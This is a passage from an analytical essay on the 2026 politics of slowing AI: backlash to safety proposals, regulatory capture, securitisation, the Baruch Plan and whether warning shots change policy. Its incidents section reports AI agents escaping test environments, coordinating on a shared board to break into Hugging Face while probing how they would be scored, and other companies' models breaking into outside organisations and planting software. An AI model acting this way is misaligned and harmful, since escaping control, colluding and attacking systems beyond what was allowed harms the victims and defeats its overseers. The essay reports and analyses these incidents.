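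Many people in Silicon Valley blamed Altman's dismissal on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that takes AI risk seriously and had ties to two of the directors. But the board never said it was trying to slow AI. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, denied that the reason was a specific disagreement over safety, and a review by the law firm WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. The affair is therefore poor evidence of how people react to a safety warning. It does suggest that the board could not have enforced a pause against the wishes of its staff, who could have continued their work at Microsoft.

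### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a safety plan and be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued a developer whose violation led to mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's investment firm opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and eight other California Democrats in Congress. They argued that it would drive companies out of the state and that Congress should set the rules for frontier AI. Their best argument was that developers of open models, who publish the weights, can't shut down other people's copies or control what people do with them.

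Some opponents of the bill made less careful claims. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how others would misuse their models. The closest provision in the bill was a perjury penalty for false statements to the state, and Wiener later removed it. Anthropic asked for changes that would weaken the state's power to act before harm occurred. After Wiener made many of them, the company said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

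Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed Wiener's milder SB 53, which has no shutdown requirement. So the resistance weakened California's rules and delayed them by a year. Some opponents also changed their minds. Ro Khanna, one of the eight Democrats, now plans a federal bill against self-improving AI.

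### Paris and the fight over state laws

Governments held summits on AI safety in Britain in 2023 and in South Korea in 2024, where companies promised to publish safety policies. France hosted the next one in February 2025, called it the AI Action Summit and used it to announce €109 billion of investment. US Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He added that when a big company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

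Exaggerated warnings only partly explain this turn. The United States also had a new government, and France wanted investment. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model nearly as good as the best American ones, which made competition with China seem more urgent than the risk of losing control of AI. In March OpenAI cited Chinese competition when it asked the Trump administration for relief from state AI laws.

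Its request became part of a campaign for federal preemption, a national law that overrides state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. This time the backlash was against loosening the rules. Republican governors and child-safety groups were among those who protested, and the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to one. In December Trump signed an executive order directing federal lawyers to challenge state laws, and his allies revived the effort in Congress in June 2026. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as arguing that any federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling".

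The 99–1 vote counts against Amodei's claim that AI safety became polarised and gridlocked. Senators of both parties defended state laws that their constituents liked, but none of those laws did much to slow AI.

### The answers to Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic called for stronger rules three times in 2026 and asked for more each time. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described American politics as very slow. He wanted mandatory tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September he asked companies and governments to pace AI development together. In November he asked Congress to let regulators block training and to impose a longer version of Anthropic's 14-day wait on every frontier company.

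David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, led the opposition. In August he called Amodei's plan for federal oversight "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would be held up waiting for tests while China won, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026). Sacks had already questioned Anthropic's motives in May 2025 and accused it of "fear-mongering" that October, so the calls of 2026 can't have created his opposition.

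In September, David Sacks told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, because their companies led the field and needed nobody's permission. He thought they should not form a cartel or make their own restraint conditional on rules for competitors. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes him as adding that slowing down was good business anyway, since a damaging cyberattack would expose them to huge lawsuits and customers wanted reliable models. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta similarly argued that nobody buys a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*.

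If Sacks is right about the lawsuits, the companies have a selfish reason to prevent accidents that a court could trace to them. That reason is much weaker for extinction, because nobody could sue afterward. His advice also assumes that a leader can slow down without losing its lead, which is doubtful when leads last only a few months.

The clearest backlash was a lawsuit filed on 18 September, in which four subscribers to AI services accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow down. According to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Đơn kiện cáo buộc Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI và Google thỏa thuận*, the subscribers accept that a company may slow down by itself but say that competitors may not do so together. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Whatever the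 court decides, the case gives executives a reason to be careful about supporting each other's proposals in public.

Antitrust lawyers disagree about how the law applies to an agreement to slow down. John Bergmayer, of the consumer group Public Knowledge, told Clubic that competition economists look at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its purpose, so the companies would have done better to talk about joint safety procedures. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

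The November essay also drew criticism for being too weak. Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei had blamed the earlier backlash on religious language and extreme demands. He avoided both in this essay, and opponents still attacked his moderate proposals, which slightly undermines his theory.

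### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry or its largest companies get the government to write or enforce rules in their favor. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation usually exists to benefit the industry it regulates. Safety rules can help big companies because much of the cost of complying is the same whatever a company's size. A rule that costs $20 million a year to follow would take half the revenue of a start-up earning $40 million a year, but only 0.03% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Large companies can also afford lobbyists to influence the details of the rules.

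AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* applies this charge to the White House accord of September. The accord suggests its measures might later become law. If they do, the six companies that signed it will have helped write the rules and will already comply with them, while smaller developers will have to start from nothing. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) extends the charge to the proposed evaluators, alleging that money and personal relationships tie them to Anthropic, and Sacks says the same of METR.

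Amodei replies that his law would apply only to frontier companies and would not protect them from lawsuits, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. This deals with most of the danger to small start-ups. It helps less with a company growing fast enough to challenge the leaders, since the rules would start to apply to it just as it became a serious competitor.

The proposed waiting period is harder to explain as regulatory capture. A leader with a three-month advantage would have to wait two or three months before using its new model for research, while competitors with weaker models might not have to wait at all. A company trying to protect its lead would be unlikely to ask for this, though a company that was behind might, and some of Anthropic's critics say Anthropic is behind.

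SB 1047 is also hard to reconcile with the theory, because it exempted small developers and burdened large ones, and OpenAI, Google and Meta fought it. They may want only rules they have written themselves, but then the accusation should depend on what a rule says, not just on whether a company supports it. Alberto adds that Amodei was calling for safety regulation long before he had the power to impose it.

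The ties between evaluators and companies are a weakness, though METR published the awkward finding that Anthropic was speeding up. A government could reduce the problem by choosing and paying the evaluators itself. It could address Sacks's worry about queues by letting a company go ahead if the regulator hasn't objected by a set deadline.

A rule can be good even if a company would profit from it. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists because they opposed drinking and the bootleggers because they sold alcohol illegally. Andreessen has used the comparison to discredit AI regulation. The comparison gives legislators a reason to check a bill for clauses that serve companies' interests, but it gives no reason to think that the people warning about AI are wrong about the harm.

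### Alarms that proved wrong

In 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was research director, withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. James Czerniawski, writing in The Blaze (2026), points out that GPT-2 now looks primitive and that no disaster followed when others built far better models. He concludes that failed predictions should make people demand more evidence for the next ones, and that each stronger model can't be a new excuse for government control. Sacks grants that loss of control is a legitimate worry but says there is no evidence to justify the level of alarm.

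In 2019 OpenAI warned that GPT-2 could be misused, not that it could cause extinction, and it published the full model nine months later, so the precaution required little sacrifice. The absence of a disaster since then is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If each of five new models carried a 10% chance of catastrophe, there would still be a 59% chance that none of them caused one, so a safe record should reduce the fear somewhat but not remove it.

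Czerniawski's argument is stronger when he asks for specifics. Amodei himself now writes that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones.

According to Amodei, anyone who followed the 2023 letter's advice to pause would have made sacrifices for little gain. He says this has changed, because today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study.

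The incidents of 2026 are better evidence than the forecasts, but the two sides interpret them differently. Czerniawski sees failures that engineers can fix by isolating their test environments and monitoring their models. He also accepts that Anthropic found reckless behaviour in the models themselves, which better isolation would contain but not remove. The fixes require slower development if models improve faster than companies can make them safe.

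### Who would control AI

An agency that could block any powerful model would have great control over the economy. A president could use it to reward friendly companies or to punish those whose models gave unwelcome answers. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but does not discuss aligning the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker. Czerniawski fears that an international agreement would also import European restrictions on speech.

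The policy analyst Samuel Hammond replies that people first secured their liberty by accepting a higher power that stopped them from killing each other. He argues that uncontrolled AI self-improvement could itself concentrate power, perhaps in one company. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes him and adds that if AI outperformed people at everything, keeping officials out of the way would not leave ordinary citizens in charge.

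The strength of this reply depends on Hammond's forecast. He extended the trend in release dates and got roughly one new frontier model a day by January 2027, though he doubted that companies would release them that often. If progress is much slower than he expects, the agency could become dangerous before the AI does. Courts and a narrow legal mandate would reduce that danger, and Amodei proposes that regulators follow a defined procedure before blocking a model.

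In November some of Anthropic's competitors accused it of wanting to give power to AI itself. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that people should not accept handing society over to AI, and Altman compared life under benevolent machines to that of a pampered labrador. Amodei called the accusation absurd, according to Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that days later Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human ability. By then these competitors were using the danger of AI to criticize each other instead of dismissing it.

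### When a warning starts a race

Warnings can also persuade people to build AI sooner. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic took the warnings seriously, and each company became another competitor. In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first, and they founded OpenAI that year. Amodei and others later left OpenAI because they thought it took the dangers too lightly, and founded Anthropic.

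Amodei hopes that Anthropic's example will start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that other companies then copy both the safety practices and the rush towards superintelligence, and that this does more harm than good if the practices are inadequate.

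Governments can react in the same way. Securitisation, a term that Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and other scholars of international relations developed in the 1990s, means presenting a matter as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. A leader names something that must survive and what threatens it. If the audience accepts this, the government can do things that normal politics would not allow, such as taking over companies or suspending laws. Attempts can fail, as when some governments presented Covid-19 as a threat to survival but many citizens cared more about the economic damage from restrictions.

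The exceptional measures a leader takes on AI depend largely on what the leader names as the threat. A leader who names AI itself may ban it, while one who names China is more likely to launch a crash programme to build it first.

An official will want to race if she thinks a Chinese superintelligence is more likely than losing control of an American one, and just as bad. Officials are likely to understand the reason for racing before the reason for stopping, because a military official can easily imagine what a rival would do with a powerful weapon, whereas the evidence on whether anyone can control superintelligence is technical and disputed.

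### The valley of doom

Futerman, who wrote *The Manhattan Trap* with Corin Katzke, built a theory on this problem in 2025. He calls a government "awake" to AGI if it takes superintelligence seriously, understands that it might give one country a decisive advantage, and sees a threat to survival. He describes three routes to slowing AI:

- **General worries.** Voters angry about lost jobs, fraud or harm to children push politicians to restrict AI. Public fears have already slowed nuclear power and, in Europe, genetically modified crops. This needs little awareness of AGI, but the restrictions may cover only products and leave research alone.
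- **Existential risk.** Leaders come to see the AI itself as the threat. A few worried officials can achieve modest steps, such as Britain's AI institute, while a treaty with China would need a government that was fully convinced.
- **National security.** Leaders conclude that racing would endanger their own country, for example because a rival might attack its data centres.

The "valley of doom" lies between low and full awareness.

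| How alert the government is | What it fears most | What could slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly | Lost jobs and other everyday harms | Public pressure |
| Moderately | A rival building superintelligence first | Only the national-security argument |
| Fully | Superintelligence that nobody can control | Strict laws and a treaty |

In the middle row, fear of the rival overrides both public pressure and fear of the AI. Futerman considers the remaining route fragile, because a government may decide that its data centres are safe from attack or that its rival has hidden ones. A campaigner who alerts the government could therefore make things worse unless the government then becomes fully alert. Futerman admits that "awake" combines several different things in one scale.

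### Aschenbrenner's essay

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AGI was plausible by 2027, that superintelligence would soon follow, and that controlling it was an unsolved problem. He nevertheless wanted the United States to secure its laboratories, build enormous data centres and stay well ahead of China, and he expected the government to take over the effort.

Aschenbrenner wanted America to have a large lead partly so that it could use some of it for safety at the critical moment. But a government that followed his advice would fund the race immediately and would still have to decide later to slow down, when its lead looked most valuable. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The recommendation fits Futerman's prediction, though Aschenbrenner may not have influenced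 the commission and Congress did not create the programme.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up, but only after international controls were working. Bernard Baruch, its representative at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity and inspect every country. Violators would face punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto.

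The Soviet Union instead wanted all bombs banned and destroyed before controls began, and it refused to give up its veto. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have had to admit inspectors and stop their research while America still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, America would have disarmed before anyone could check for a secret Soviet programme. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks. In December the UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949.

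The American offer was conditional, so America gave up nothing when the Soviets refused. The episode supports the claim that fear of a rival can outweigh fear of a weapon, but it is a problem for the hopeful end of Futerman's scale. Both governments had seen what happened to Hiroshima, and it is hard to imagine them much more alert to the danger. They failed because neither trusted the other to follow if it went first. The superpowers agreed to limit missile defences in 1972, when both had large arsenals and satellites that could check compliance, so awareness may matter less than verification and a belief that neither side can win.

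### American policy in 2026

The Trump administration resembles a government in the valley in some ways. According to a letter by Bernie Sanders that thezvi reproduces, the head of the CIA called AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". Trump also put his intelligence director in charge of a new AI force. Yet he refused to slow down and spoke of winning.

But a government that believed its survival depended on beating China to superintelligence would not have agreed to sell China H200 chips for a share of the proceeds, and it would probably have taken more control of the companies than a voluntary accord gives it. The administration seems to treat AI as a very important industry, which places it nearer the top row of the table, where public pressure can still work. The coming Congress may show whether that pressure works.

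Futerman's theory is hard to test because he offers no way to measure how awake a government is. The theory would fit whatever the administration did, since racing harder would put it in the valley and slowing down would put it above or below the valley. Britain's response suggests that the theory is also incomplete. Its prime minister has warned of a dangerous tipping point and responded by asking for an international agreement, not by trying to build superintelligence first. Britain has little chance of winning such a race, so a stronger belief in superintelligence gives it less reason to join one. If that explains Britain's response, campaigners run little risk of speeding up the race when they alert governments other than those of the United States and China.

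## Whether accidents and disasters bring costly action

Many people who want to slow AI expect little to happen until something goes badly wrong. A warning event, or warning shot, is an incident short of catastrophe that shows a danger to people who had not acted on it. If such events reliably lead states and companies to make sacrifices, the weak response to AI so far may only mean that AI has not yet hurt enough people. Several AI systems escaped their developers' control in 2026, so there is now some evidence on whether warning events have this effect.

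### The hope and the objections

Early writers on AI safety often assumed there would be no warning events, because they expected AI to go from seemingly harmless to unstoppable very quickly. According to *Preparing for a warning shot*, this assumption is weaker now, partly because today's models are much better at some tasks than at others. Such a model might be able to attempt something dangerous but not succeed at it.

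It is less clear that people would react. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, infers that people hesitate mainly for fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it lets people leave without embarrassment because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

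Yudkowsky argues that AGI will have no fire alarm, because people can always explain away signs that it is near. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people could conclude that chess required less intelligence than it seemed to. Experts may not notice in time either. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother flew two years later.

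By 2026 Yudkowsky looked about half right. AI researchers still disagreed about whether AGI already existed, but embarrassment no longer seemed to be the main obstacle to acting. When more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", the signatories could see that their colleagues were worried too, which is roughly what a fire alarm achieves. Their companies kept building AI anyway. Unlike a student leaving a smoky room, a company that leaves the AI race may lose most of its value.

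People who promise to act after a warning event have often not decided what would count as one. The pseudonymous essayist gwern calls the idea circular, because it amounts to saying that people will be convinced by whatever turns out to be convincing. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* describes a researcher who, when asked for an example, suggested an AI taking control of a data centre, which would probably be too late.

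The same post cites a study in which people who disagreed about AI risk looked for evidence that would change their minds. The sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, and would have raised it to 1% if evaluators had found an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. A 1% risk could justify a large sacrifice, although the post describes it as too low to make much difference. Suppose a one-year pause would remove a tenth of the risk and cost the United States $500 billion. At $10 million a life, the pause would be worth $340 billion to Americans if the risk were 0.1%, and $3.4 trillion if it were 1%. At 1%, the sceptics would have good reason to support a pause while still thinking catastrophe very unlikely.

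In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022), Nate Soares bases his doubts on Covid-19. Even after the pandemic had killed millions, the world did not ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. By his account, only a few researchers wanted to do this work, and no large industry depended on it. If governments can't stop that, he argues, they are unlikely to stop AI, which has enormous economic forces behind it.

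Covid-19 is only one case, and people who replied to Soares offered others. Governments fixed the Year 2000 computer bug before it did much damage, and they track asteroids that have never hit a city. The record on gain-of-function research is itself mixed. In October 2014, after a few minor accidents with anthrax and other germs at its own laboratories, the US government stopped funding some of this research for three years, although nobody had died. After the Covid-19 pandemic began, it did not move to stop funding the work again until 2025. In 2014 it was clear whose laboratories were at fault, and the government could stop the research just by withholding grants.

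People can also learn the wrong lesson from a disaster. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a 2025 supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy first attempt that people could survive and learn from. Any warning would come from a weaker AI, so people might draw conclusions unrelated to superintelligence. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

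In August 2026 the AI researcher David Scott Krueger replied to this kind of pessimism in *Warning Shots: A Theory*. He thinks comparisons with past disasters are misleading because politicians could usually wait for those disasters to happen without risking their own lives, whereas a single AI incident could kill everyone, including them. Once politicians understand this, he argues, they should treat AI as seriously as a possible war. His best comparison is nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one.

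But governments that grasped the power of nuclear weapons early responded by building them. The behavior of the heads of the leading AI companies also counts against his theory. In 2023 they signed a statement that AI might cause extinction, which would include their own deaths, and they kept building AI. Danger to a leader's own life gives him a strong reason to stop only if he thinks stopping would make him much safer, and he may not think so if he expects a rival to continue.

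### Why some disasters change policy

Political scientists have studied why some accidents lead to new laws while others are soon forgotten. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, summarises John Kingdon's 1984 description of policymaking as three separate streams. The problem stream contains the issues competing for officials' attention, the policy stream contains proposed solutions, and the political stream includes the public mood, interest groups and which party is in power. A major change becomes likely when somebody joins all three during a brief opening, which Kingdon called a policy window.

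Policies often exist before the problems they are used to address. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces this idea to the "garbage can" model of 1972, in which people in organisations look for problems to fit their existing solutions as well as for solutions to their existing problems. For example, some American officials already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that these officials used the attacks as an occasion to invade, though Iraq had little to do with them.

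Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis that pushes a problem to the top of the agenda. Thomas Birkland defined the term more precisely in the 1990s. In *After Disaster*, he compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or reveals that harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. He says "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will get.

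*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reviews why some events influence policy more than others. Sudden and severe events have more influence. The way people describe the cause also matters, because it narrows the range of solutions they will consider. School shootings get enormous attention but seldom change American policy, because each side of the gun debate heavily promotes its own explanation. Opportunities for policy change usually come after several events rather than one, but the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

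Many laws passed after disasters only give more money to existing programmes, so a new law does not prove that anyone has learned from the disaster. Interest also soon falls as people become less alarmed and discover what the solution would cost, so delay favours whoever would have to pay for it.

### Four earlier cases

The table compares four well-known episodes in which people restrained a dangerous activity or technology. They are not a random sample, so they can suggest what matters but can't show how often warnings work.

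| Case | What came first | Who paid | How fast people acted | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A warning from scientists, with no accident | Biologists | Within months | About seven months, then rules that soon loosened |
| Nuclear power: Three Mile Island | An accident with no known deaths | Power companies and their customers | Within days | Almost a year for new operating licences |
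| Nuclear power: Chernobyl | An accident that killed about 30 people within months | Electricity customers in countries that closed reactors | 18 months in Italy | Decades in Italy, hardly at all in France |
| Ozone | A scientific theory, then a hole in the ozone layer | Chemical companies and buyers of their products | 13 years after the theory, two after the hole | Still in force |
| Covid-19 | Mass illness and death | Almost everyone | Within weeks | From a few weeks to almost three years |

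**Recombinant DNA.** In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they might create dangerous microbes. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the risk. The US government issued guidelines based on those precautions in 1976, then relaxed most of them within a few years because the experiments had done no harm.

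In the Asilomar case, as with AI, the people closest to the research raised the alarm before there were any victims. But most of them worked in publicly funded laboratories, and a biologist who waited lost several months and perhaps a discovery, with no trillion-dollar company at stake. Berg wrote in 2008 that such an agreement had become harder because so many scientists now worked for private companies. Asilomar therefore supports the idea that experts will make a small sacrifice without a disaster, but it provides little evidence about whether they would make a large one.

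In March 1979 a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted. The accident released little radiation, but regulators stopped granting operating licences for almost a year and required expensive changes to existing plants. American power companies did not start building a new reactor for decades. The accident was only part of the reason, since rising costs and slower growth in demand for electricity had already caused orders to collapse.

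Chernobyl was far worse, but national responses to it varied more. After the Soviet reactor exploded in April 1986, countries agreed in only five months on a convention requiring them to tell each other about nuclear accidents. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and the country's last reactors closed in 1990. France continued to use nuclear power, and the other reactors at Chernobyl kept producing electricity, the last of them until 2000. Western power companies could say that the Soviet design was unusually dangerous, much as an AI company can blame an accident on a competitor's careless testing.

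Large companies have already committed money to nuclear power, as they have to AI. But a country that closes its reactors can get electricity elsewhere. Italy, for example, has imported a lot of electricity from France, much of it nuclear. A country that stops developing advanced AI could also buy it from abroad, but might then depend on a rival for a technology with great military value.

**Ozone.** In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, before anyone had proved what caused the hole, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by the end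 of the century. They later agreed to phase out CFCs completely, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and paid poorer countries to take part.

The protocol is the most encouraging of the four cases, because governments made a binding and lasting commitment on incomplete evidence. But it was also very good value. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that it would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion even if the United States had acted alone, so it did not need to trust its rivals before acting. DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits from 1986 and could expect to sell the substitutes.

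The treaty offers slight support for Krueger's theory too. President Ronald Reagan, whose government backed it, had had skin cancers removed from his nose. Kingdon lists a policymaker's personal experience among the things that can push a problem onto the agenda, though nobody knows whether the cancers influenced Reagan.

By April 2020 governments had told about half of the world's people to stay at home to slow the spread of Covid-19. Of the cases here, only this one shows that democracies can accept a huge economic loss within weeks. However, people could see hospitals filling up, and most of them were protecting themselves as well as others. Closing restaurants also didn't give a country's rivals a decisive advantage, because the virus was hurting them too.

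People gave up much less to prevent the next pandemic. According to one of the replies to Soares, Congress dropped $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from the US administration's original spending plans. DeLeo and colleagues found that Covid-19 dominated the agendas of Congress and the news media but had not yet led to much learning that would apply to similar dangers. They argue that the pandemic was not a classic focusing event, because it developed over a long time, affected every region and did not surprise experts. The distinction between fighting a disaster and preventing one is crucial for AI, because governments could impose restrictions after the coronavirus had started to spread, but if a superintelligence escaped human control, it might be too late for restrictions to work.

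### What happened in 2026

The first alarm of 2026 came from a demonstration of what an AI could do, rather than from an accident. In April, Anthropic announced the software flaws that the AI, Mythos, had found. Security specialists worried that criminals with a similar tool could exploit such flaws faster than companies could repair them, but for most people nothing stopped working.

The July incident was more serious. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. According to thezvi,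 OpenAI's models had been able to use such a board for months during training, but the company discovered this only after the attack.

Other companies then found problems of their own. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April, Anadolu Agency reported. Software planted by one of the models ran on 15 systems. Meta also reported that a model had escaped its control. The companies disclosed these incidents after internal reviews, so the attack on Hugging Face probably revealed failures that would otherwise have stayed hidden for longer, a benefit that a warning event can bring even if nobody slows down.

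Some people concluded that development should stop. Geoffrey Irving, a prominent safety researcher, said it was no longer rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier company. He thought the danger had become great enough to justify one company stopping alone, and that this would make it easier for others to follow. thezvi did not quite agree but was less confident than he had been two weeks earlier.

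Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, demanding that they pause. He quoted promises from all three companies to stop if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards, and argued that this had happened. But Anthropic had already dropped its promise, and OpenAI, which had just locked down Astra, began releasing it within weeks.

### What the incidents caused

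The incidents did not cause all the steps that followed. Some were already under way. Axios reported, for example, that the Federal Trade Commission had begun investigating AI companies before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Other steps had several causes. The table separates the main steps on this basis, as far as the public evidence allows.

| Step | Did the incidents cause it? | What the actor gave up |
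|---|---|---|
| Employees' "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | Partly, but Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar calls in June | Almost nothing |
| OpenAI's slower training, August | Mostly, though Astra's abilities also required stricter safeguards | About two weeks of some training |
| Anthropic's halt to outside hacking tests and some riskier training, August | Yes | Several weeks of that work |
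| Sanders's demand for a pause, August | Yes | Nothing |
| OpenAI's broader pause, September | Yes, after a further escape | 11 days of its most advanced work |
| US–China channel for reporting AI incidents, September | Probably in part | Almost nothing |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining, disclosed in October | Amodei denies it | At least six weeks |
| FRONTIER Act in Congress, June | No, it came before the July attack | Nothing so far |
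| EU enforcement powers over frontier models, August | No, an earlier law had set the date | Very little |

The incidents clearly changed what the companies did. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped ongoing work and gave the failures as a reason. But Amodei says no incident prompted the longest delay. The incidents may still have influenced it indirectly, since he argues that today's models misbehave in ways researchers can now study.

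Governments reacted much less. The EU's postponement of its rules on high-risk AI took effect as planned, a week after OpenAI found out that its agents were responsible. These rules had little to do with the attack, but the timing shows how little it disturbed existing policy. In Washington, the attack was a clear problem and bills such as the FRONTIER Act offered possible solutions, but the president opposed slowing down, so what Kingdon calls the political stream was missing. Elections can change that without any new accident, and Congress will have different leaders in January 2027.

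The July attack had a clear culprit, a feature that mattered in the earlier cases. OpenAI identified its own agents as responsible, which avoided a long dispute like the one scientists still have over the origin of Covid-19. Cheap remedies, such as better isolation and monitoring, were also available, and OpenAI resumed work once it had applied them. A lasting slowdown would not have been cheap, and the tools for one were not ready. In their letter, employees were still asking governments to develop them.

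The attack did not visibly harm ordinary people. The victim was a company most voters had probably never heard of, and few people based their vote on AI in November. The Covid-19 restrictions suggest that people will give up a great deal when they can see others dying and expect to be next. When the harm is harder to see, as with the ozone layer or recombinant DNA, people seem to accept a remedy only if they have to give up little.

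The response to the attack roughly followed the pattern of the earlier cases. It was real but brief, and it dealt mainly with the failures that had just occurred. The incidents may still have more effect, because several failures together can create an opportunity for action that a single failure does not, and Congress took more than a year to act after the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

### Which events might do more

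*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), an analysis in favour of halting frontier development, lists what would be needed for an event to produce a useful response. The event would have to happen early enough and be shocking, sudden and unexpected. People would have to blame AI for it and want less AI development as a result, not more. A suitable policy would also have to be ready.

A pandemic created with AI's help would shock people, but they might not blame AI for it. Investigators still haven't settled where the 1918 influenza came from. Proving that an AI had helped design a virus would be harder still, especially if the culprit had spread the work over several accounts and models. People might also want more AI to develop vaccines. Governments coping with mass illness would have little time for AI policy, and AI development might continue almost undisturbed.

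An attack on essential services is easier to connect with AI, and its effect depends on whether it disrupts people's daily lives. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, which then shut its pipeline. The shutdown caused petrol shortages and queues, and the White House became involved. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians, but the outage lasted only a few hours and drew little attention outside the security profession. Neither attack used today's AI agents. If an AI-assisted attack closed hospitals for a week, companies would argue that defenders needed better AI, and many governments would probably agree at first. That argument would become less convincing if attacks continued despite better defences.

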